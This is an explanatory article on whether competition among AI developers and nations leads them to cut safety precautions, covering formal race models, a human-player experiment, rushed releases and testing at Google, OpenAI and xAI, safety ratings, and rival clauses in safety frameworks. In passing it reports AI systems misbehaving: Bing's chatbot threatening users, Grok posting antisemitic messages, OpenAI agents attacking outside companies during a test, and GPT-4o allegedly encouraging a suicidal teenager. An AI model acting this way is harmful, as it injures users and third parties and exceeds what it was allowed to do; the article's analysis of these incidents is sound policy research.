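# Does competition among AI developers and nations push them to cut safety corners?

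## How a race could reduce safety: the 2013 model and later tests of it

Policy writers use the term frontier developers for the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies compete for customers, researchers and investment, and the governments of the United States and China both treat progress in AI as a national interest. Many researchers, former employees and company leaders say this rivalry makes the technology more dangerous. They argue that each developer or country is under pressure to move faster because rivals might get there first, a pressure known as race dynamics. A developer may then cut safety corners to gain time, by shortening tests, omitting a safety document, weakening a safeguard or dropping a safety promise. If each competitor lowers its precautions because the others do, this is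 called a race to the bottom.

Some critics of this argument expect buyers to punish unsafe products, so that competition rewards care. Anthropic's version of this view is the "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds and rivals copy its safety practices. Other critics accept that rushing is harmful but argue that losing to a less careful company or a rival state would be worse.

Much of the dispute concerns precautions that outsiders can observe. Before a release, a developer tests its model for dangerous abilities and reports the results in a system card, also called a model card. Many developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. Some make unilateral commitments, which are promises that apply whatever their rivals do.

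To show that competition made AI development less safe, researchers have to establish that a developer reduced a precaution, that competition caused the reduction, and that risk rose as a result. A shorter test or a missing system card is not enough evidence, because a company might test for fewer days after automating the tests, or drop a rule because it never worked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, similarly argues that competition can affect testing, safety margins and release dates, but that researchers have to establish each effect in its own setting, and that liability or the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant traced severe harm scenarios to "corner-cutting on safety, pressures to deploy". This is an expert's judgment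 about a mechanism, and it does not establish any of the three points for a given company.

### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a shared scientific review of AI risks. The review's treatment of competition has changed with each edition. The interim version of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), listed competition for market share first among four "cross-cutting societal risk factors", meaning conditions that make harms more likely or more severe. The reason given was that a leading model costs a great deal to train but little to provide to each additional user, so the first company with the best model may capture much of the market. The report also extended the argument to states, which might use lax rules to attract AI companies.

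The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), moved the argument into a chapter on risk management and added economic detail. It estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million and that answering one query cost a few cents. In other industries with high fixed costs, low marginal costs and strong network effects, firms under heavy competition have tended to underinvest in safety. Some early commercial airlines, for example, cut corners on safety procedures to keep their fares competitive. But the report acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were "currently lacking", so the case rested on theory and on analogy with other industries. It also noted that a risky release could damage a company's reputation, and that over the long run this concern might outweigh the short-term pressure to rush.

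The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), lists competition under "market failures", alongside harms that fall on people other than the developer. According to the report, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and countries may face a similar trade-off. Several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence of their long-term effect was limited. In all three editions, the claim is only that competition *may* lead developers to take less care.

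### The model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, presented the first formal version of the argument, before the companies' present rivalry began. It models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to its own *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

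Because *s* is at most 1, µ measures how much skill counts in the race compared with risk-taking. A team gains little by skimping on safety when µ is large, but when µ is close to 0, the winner depends almost entirely on how much each team skimps.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Real teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

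They solved the model for three states of knowledge. In the simplest, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing to a rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *es*, and the expected gain is ε*es*/µ.
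- In the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *es*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = µ/(*en*)

whenever µ is below *en*. If µ is *en* or more, every team takes complete precautions. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. The number of teams matters here only through the loss. An extra bit of recklessness buys the same extra chance of winning however many rivals there are, but a team that seldom wins seldom bears the consequences of its own recklessness.

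With private information, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a limit of 1. Weaker teams take more risk to compensate, though the most capable team still wins.

With public information, every team knows everything, and the leader's choice of safety level depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. To catch up, the second team would have to cut its safety to Δ below the leader's level, *s*, so winning would be worth *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, the highest that doesn't make a challenge worthwhile, again up to 1.

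### A worked example

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 1.5:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk, but the effect of information is less obvious. Without information, the two hostile teams in the first row both choose a safety level of 0.75. If each knows only its own capability, a team at the top of the range still chooses 0.75, but every weaker team chooses less. The better of two random teams has a capability of 1.0 on average, which corresponds to a safety level of 0.5. When information is public, the danger is instead a small gap between the top two teams. With two teams the gap averages 0.5, so the leader can again choose only about half of full safety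 and stay ahead. With five teams the average gap between first and second falls to 0.25, and the risk rises to 75%.

In the last row, public information is slightly safer than private information. At *e* = 0.5 the trailing team cares less about losing, so the leader takes complete precautions once it is half a unit ahead. Two random teams are at least that far apart in about 44% of races. A team that knows only its own capability cannot tell when it has such a lead, so it takes less than complete precautions unless its capability is at the very top of the range. Public information is still riskier than no information, which carries no risk at all here. Its advantage over private information also disappears when skill counts for much more than risk-taking, because the risk under private information falls faster as µ grows.

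The rule about the number of teams also has an exception when information is private and µ is high. Extra teams can then make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. At µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the formula gives a risk of about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues used these results to recommend building trust between groups, merging projects, and preferring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or *e* for a real AI company.

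### What the model leaves out

In the 2013 model, competition is the only reason to reduce safety, so its answer to the second of the three questions is an assumption rather than a finding. The model's results depend mostly on three further assumptions.

The 2013 model assumes that the winner takes everything. High training costs and cheap distribution make this plausible for some markets, but a company that comes second with a good product may still make money from it, which would give it less reason to take risks with safety.

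The 2013 model assumes that safety work affects a team's progress only by slowing it down. That assumption fits a month of extra testing before a release, but it fits less well when safety work also makes an AI system more reliable and so easier to sell.

The model also contains no customers, regulators or courts. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats the race to the bottom as a collective action problem, where each company makes a sensible choice but all end up worse off. It adds that the "bottom" need not be very low, because outside pressures can raise it to a level of product safety that regulators and consumers generally accept. It is uncertain how far the law does this for AI. Bengio and colleagues noted that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread across developers, application builders and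 users.

Two models from late 2026 relax some of these assumptions and reach different conclusions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) keeps the race but makes the prize less certain. Three labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. They pass through a "takeoff period" that runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of commercial leadership but doesn't guarantee it. A lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, which makes each later stage less dangerous.

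Gan then asked how much danger a month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. For a lab in a race, the threshold is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the value of a head start in the contest and π the prize's share of what is at stake. Under a common rule that binds every lab, the threshold is just *r*. With Gan's numbers the common rule accepts a month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by 0.25 percent. A racing lab demands 8.3 percent. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize, and a small part from the fact that each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.

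The racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and then adjusted the strength of the contest until they did. The model's result is the difference between the race and the common rule, which depends on these inputs. If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, no contest strength reproduces the assumed race. The common rule is also drastic, since it leaves 0.06% of computing power for capability research. A rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 47%.

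Even so, the model helps clarify the debate on pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. In the model, limiting one lab achieves much less than limiting all of them. Requiring more safety research helps, but labs offset part of the benefit by racing faster. When Gan raised every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the risk fell from 75% to about 54%, while capability research rose from 50% to 75%. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit how fast capabilities advance.

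Gan's result on openness is compatible with the 2013 model because the two models deal with different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues let teams learn how far apart they are, which leaves the gap in place. In Gan's model, if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, the gap closes. Nobody can then get ahead, so the labs slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan adds that real releases come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals.

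*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) introduces customers and accidents. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for customer service. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice loses the agency money and damages its reputation. A safer chatbot reduces these losses and lets the agency take business from its competitors. Competition therefore leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits.

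The provider may invest too little in safety, because its safety work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. Frontier developers are in the provider's position when they sell access to their models, so the encouraging half of the result applies mainly to their customers. Tsoy's main model has a single provider, so it does not test how rivalry between frontier developers affects safety. It also covers everyday errors, such as toxic or unqualified answers, and excludes catastrophes, for which a damaged reputation would be a poor deterrent. Within those limits, it shows that "competition reduces safety" is too broad a claim, because the effect depends a lot on who bears the losses when something goes wrong.

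### An experiment with human players

A model's predictions follow from its assumptions, and people may behave differently. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported a test with pairs of paid participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half.

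Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later ran the game with AI models as players and set out its payoffs in *Humans Are More Diverse*. In each round, a Safe player earned 1.0 against a Safe rival and 0.6 against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe player earned more in either case, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2.0 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. Unsafe play could hurt a player only after the race, when a winner faced a random draw that could wipe out the prize and all earlier earnings. The chance of losing everything was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who finished behind faced no draw.

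Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two hypotheses. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and a person's general taste for risk, measured with a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. Unsafe play did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% groups, and players often chose Unsafe even when the maximum was 90%.

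They then searched the data for other patterns. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onward. The most consistent predictor was the rival's last move. A player's odds of playing Unsafe nearly doubled after the rival had done so, with the other terms in the regression at their baseline. The evidence on race position is weaker, although the paper's title stresses it. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect of being ahead reversed. Both findings are exploratory because the researchers looked for them after their planned tests had failed, so only a new experiment could confirm them.

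The response to a rival's move resembles the step-by-step decline that Armstrong and colleagues imagined, and it appeared in real people with money at stake. It does not show that competition made them reckless, because every participant had a rival under the same rules and there were no solo developers for comparison. The setback also fell only on the winner, whereas the public worries that AI will harm everyone else.

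The game also hasn't settled whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Pham and colleagues ran it with three to five AI players and found no steady rise in Unsafe play as the group grew. Some of their models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so the result is weak evidence about AI systems, and even weaker about companies.

Pham and colleagues say such a game is valuable because it gives researchers control, letting them change one condition and observe how choices change. A real company's decision to release a model involves safety staff, lawyers, executives and investors, any of whom may delay it or speed it up. The company also risks losing customers, must obey laws, and can negotiate with its rivals. A laboratory game can suggest reactions to look for in that process, such as a company relaxing a rule soon after a competitor does, but checking whether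 companies react that way requires evidence from their own records.

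## Faster releases and shorter tests after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Kevin Roose of the New York Times later reported that OpenAI's leaders feared a rival would release a chatbot first, so they had staff prepare one from an older model in about two weeks. Anthropic already had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, but held it back until March 2023, saying it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Google had also been cautious with similar technology. Because ChatGPT became popular so suddenly, we can compare one company's release decisions before and after a competitor overtook it, which was not possible with the 2013 model or the laboratory game.

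### The response at Google and Microsoft

Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said that the phrase was not his, but he did not deny that someone had used it (Fortune, 2023).

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation that also appeared in Insurance Journal, draws on accounts from 18 current and former Google workers and on internal documents. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told the group upholding the company's AI principles that faster releases might require compromises. Google scored each product on its readiness for the public. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch,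 instead of 99%, on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

Google then asked employees to try Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. One wrote that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another that its scuba-diving answers could cause serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee begged colleagues not to launch Bard, in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. According to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled team members who had concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that a group of senior leaders had made the decision after seeing the evaluation, and had approved only a limited launch with better guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to the public in March, calling it an "experiment".

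This is strong evidence that Google lowered a precaution because of a competitor. The change is quantified and dated, and Gennai linked it to the pace of releases. But Google's ethics work had other problems. The company had pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, in December 2020 and February 2021, well before ChatGPT. Two employees also said that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products. The evidence that the change increased risk is weaker. Some staff thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots, and Bloomberg did not trace any injury to Bard's answers.

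Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know the company had made Google "dance". In long conversations the chatbot soon produced threats against users and a declaration of love for Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. On February 17 Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns, saying that very long sessions could confuse the model. People on both sides of the dispute could use this example. The tests before launch had missed a serious fault, but the harm was small and easy to reverse, and a simple restriction reduced the fault within days.

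### The pause letter and Hinton's departure

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. They presented this as fact but did not document a shortened test or skipped review at any company.

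Gebru, Mitchell, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major accepted that companies were racing, but objected that the letter's talk of powerful digital minds distracted from present harms such as the exploitation of workers. They wanted regulation to make companies answer for their choices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, considered a six-month pause far too short. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, argued that a pause would hold back useful research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that safety required more care but said the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. No developer paused, and Musk incorporated a new competitor, xAI, in the same month as the letter.

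Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google that spring. In an interview with the New York Times published on May 1, Hinton said Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, but was now racing to deploy it because Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its search business. Hinton feared that the competition between the companies might be impossible to stop. The same day, Hinton added on Twitter that Google had "acted very responsibly". Both statements can be true, because a company can meet its industry's standards for responsible behavior while those standards fall. Hinton had spent a decade at Google as a researcher and did not describe any particular release decision.

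### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. In July the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed these evaluations into one week to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. Three people familiar with the matter described the pressure, and one recalled that staff received invitations to the launch party before the tests had begun.

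OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of its preparedness team said a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed" and that the team had afterwards decided not to do it that way again. The team had practiced for several weeks beforehand and had agreed with company leaders to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers also examined versions of the model from early March to late June, starting about ten weeks before the launch and finishing about six weeks after it.

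The week therefore covers only part of the testing, and it can't be compared with an earlier run of the same tests because the framework was new. Even so, an OpenAI representative called the arrangement "not the best way to do it" and said the team was rethinking its whole approach. The company also warned its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results, that it would have little time to study them.

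The Post's article refers to commercial interests in general, so it is less clear whether a competitor was the reason. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's conference. If so, rivalry was the reason for the date, but this claim also depends on unnamed sources.

Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and OpenAI rated its risk low enough for release under the framework. In a later lawsuit, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that OpenAI rushed the model to beat Google and that it encouraged their son. OpenAI denies responsibility. Even if the allegations are true, more days of the same tests would probably not have revealed how the model responds to a vulnerable person over months of conversation, because the tests in the compressed week dealt with dangers such as biological weapons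 and hacking.

### What OpenAI's former insiders could see

Several people who left OpenAI have said that it put speed ahead of safety. Their accounts broadly agree, but each person saw only part of the company.

Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control far more capable future systems, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He knew firsthand what resources his team received, but a different team ran the GPT-4o evaluations. He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. His account is more relevant to whether tests were shortened, but it concerns releases before GPT-4o.

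Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when it dismissed and then reinstated Altman. In a May 2024 podcast, she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A director is well placed to know what management told the board, but less well placed to know how engineers ran a test. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause it. Toner's account is therefore better evidence of weak board oversight than of competitive pressure.

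Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told the New York Times that the company was "recklessly racing" to be first. He also said that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. Because the company acknowledged the skipped review, this example is more useful than most of the general statements. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, focused on the whole industry, saying that a lab that wants to be responsible can still face others that cut corners to catch up. His description closely matches the theory, but it is an interpretation of the companies' situation that an outsider could make almost as well.

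All of these people chose to leave and speak, and satisfied employees had less reason to do so. The most reliable evidence comes from claims that overlap with what a company admitted, such as those about the "squeezed" tests and the trial in India.

### From months to days

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers days to evaluate o3, its newest reasoning model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted a tester as saying that this was the time to be more cautious.

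The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat exaggerates the change, because GPT-4 was a large new model and OpenAI was still working out how to test it. By 2025 OpenAI could improve a model without a major new training run. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the newspaper's report, describes a growing set of automated evaluations that can keep up with a "faster cadence", along with "deep dives" by experts. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can cut the time needed to run a set of questions from weeks to hours with no loss of quality, so part of the reduction in testing time may not have made the tests any worse.

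Other tests are harder to speed up. To find out how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers may train a copy on specialized data and bring in outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. It also reported that OpenAI sometimes tested "checkpoints", versions of a model from before training ends. OpenAI responded that these were nearly identical to the final product. Neither practice has much to do with automation. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

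METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, also had limited time. Its staff wrote that they had tested o3 in "a relatively short time" with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that o3 did not reach the "High" level of danger in any of the three categories it tracks, according to the OpenAI system card. But a short test can miss abilities that a longer one would find, so a reassuring result from a short test is weaker evidence that shortening it did no harm.

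### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, though it described the model as its most capable yet. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models. Google answered that the release was "experimental", the label it had also used for Bard. It published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, 22 days after the release, and promised more detailed reports later. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that an AI governance expert called the card "meager". On April 28 Google added a 17-page document with results of specific evaluations. These showed significant improvements in areas including hacking, which Google judged not yet dangerous.

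In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at an international summit in 2024 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The lawmakers also objected that Google had not named its outside testers. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments, and a spokesperson told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and with outside experts such as Apollo Research. Google did not publish its report on the day of release, but whether this broke the commitments is debatable, because the 2024 text asks companies to report publicly on their models' capabilities but does not require them to do so by that day.

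Google's product head for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that the faster launches were partly an effort to keep up with a rapidly changing industry. Her statement supports a link between competition and the pace of releases, and the paperwork did fall behind, but neither establishes that Google tested less. For several weeks, the public was using the model while outsiders had no way to check whether it had. Later that year, OpenAI came under pressure from Google in turn, and Goldman (2025) reported in December that Altman had declared an alarm of his own over Gemini 3.

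### Grok 4, July 2025

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, with no system card at all. A day earlier, an existing version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, including praise of Hitler. xAI apologized and blamed a change to the instructions that the chatbot received.

Researchers at rival companies criticized xAI for launching Grok 4 without a model card. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and added that competition was not his reason for speaking out. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless" and said that other leading labs, for all their faults, at least tested their models before release and documented the findings. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on August 20, six weeks after the launch.

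As with Gemini, the documented failure was in disclosure, and the evidence that competition caused it is weaker than in Google's case. OpenAI and Anthropic were in the same race and did publish system cards. xAI was a newer company trying to catch up, and in the 2013 model weaker teams take more risks, but its leaders may simply see little value in such documents. No xAI employee has publicly said the omission was meant to save time. The antisemitic posts are poor evidence about Grok 4, since they came from an earlier version and had a different cause.

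### The case for competition

Some people welcome a fast race among many developers. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) that large companies and startups should build AI as fast and aggressively as they can. He mainly feared that big companies would use talk of danger to obtain rules that shut out competitors, leaving a protected cartel in control of a technology that could improve medicine, education and science. On this view, slowing down also harms the people whom better technology would have helped sooner.

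Advocates of open-source AI, who want developers to let anyone download and modify their models, also argue that openness improves safety. In an October 2023 statement organized by Mozilla, researchers and company leaders wrote that openness lets more people examine a model and find its faults, and that relying on a few companies with tight control is naive or dangerous. This argument answers the worry about hidden tests better than the worry about speed. Outsiders can study an open model without the developer's permission, but the developer cannot recall it if they find something dangerous.

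In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that races to the bottom are common, and give examples from steamboats, mining and meatpacking. Companies in those industries could leave others to pay for accidents, and buyers could not easily judge safety. The races ended once regulation made the companies bear the costs. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the danger depends on the industry and that regulators should deal with it one sector at a time.

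Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the leader. Uber, which had a lax safety culture, sold its self-driving unit after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and later closed its taxi business. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety was part of the reason Uber's and Cruise's self-driving businesses failed. They exclude military AI from their argument and present social media as a sector where things went worse.

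Investors have punished careless AI releases too. When a promotional video for Bard in February 2023 contained a factual error about a space telescope, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still launched Bard the following month. The error was also public and easy to understand, as a car crash is. But a buyer cannot see whether a developer spent a week or a month testing whether a model would help with biological weapons, and may never be harmed if the developer missed something. And in the self-driving example, it was a regulator that suspended Cruise's permits. For frontier models, that example supports the claim that competition can coexist with safety when somebody can observe failures and penalize them, a condition that was mostly absent in the three releases above.

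### Ratings from outside

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026) to make safety practices more visible. For the newest edition, released in July 2026, the institute collected public documents, news reports and survey answers about nine companies up to June 3. Seven independent experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Each expert graded only some domains, against absolute standards, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades for each domain and then averaged the domains.

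The table compares these results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025). The scores use the American scale, on which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
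| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) |

Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower in 2026, but the top three companies' scores barely changed, and a difference of 0.03 removed the plus from OpenAI's grade. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which may explain part of the decline. xAI did not return the survey, though it had for earlier editions. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor safety work from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

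The longer trend is even harder to reconcile with a simple decline. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic received a C and the other five companies, including OpenAI, received a D+ or lower, according to *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum summary. OpenAI's grade rose to C+ by December 2025, the same year its testers complained of having days instead of months. The overall grade combines the documents a company publishes, the policies it adopts and the time it spends on each test, so it can rise even when testing time falls.

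The Index also does not measure how much competitive pressure each company faces. In its summary, the Future of Life Institute assumes this pressure exists and hopes public grades will counteract it by damaging the reputation of careless companies. Companies in the same race received grades from C+ to F, so differences in leadership, money, law or willingness to disclose must also matter. To attribute a falling grade to competition, researchers would need to know why the company changed a particular practice and whether it would have done so without rivals.

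## Safety promises that depend on rivals, April 2025 to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten safety rules and cited competitors as a reason. These explanations are more direct evidence that competition affects safety decisions than a rushed test or a late system card, although a company may blame its rivals for a change it wanted anyway.

### OpenAI's charter and its rival clause

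In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

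That promise concerned a careful rival. In April 2025 OpenAI added a rule about careless ones to its Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements, on four conditions:

- It first confirms rigorously that the risk landscape has actually changed.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It concludes that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
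- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune reported criticism of the clause from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and others. The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it also lets that developer's standards influence OpenAI's. The condition on overall risk may be easy to meet, because once one dangerous model is available, a second with similar abilities may add little risk. Several companies could therefore each weaken their safeguards and correctly describe their own contribution as small. OpenAI judges all four conditions itself, but it has to announce a change that it might otherwise have made quietly.

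OpenAI has not announced that it has used the clause, so it appears not to have done so. The clause was still in force in September 2026. That May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework because its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking and because its AI agents had attacked outside companies during a test in July. Neither reason involved a rival's conduct. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still applied the 2025 version and rated Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

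### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training of more powerful models if their abilities advanced faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. A footnote in the October 2024 edition qualified this promise by allowing Anthropic to consider weaker safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

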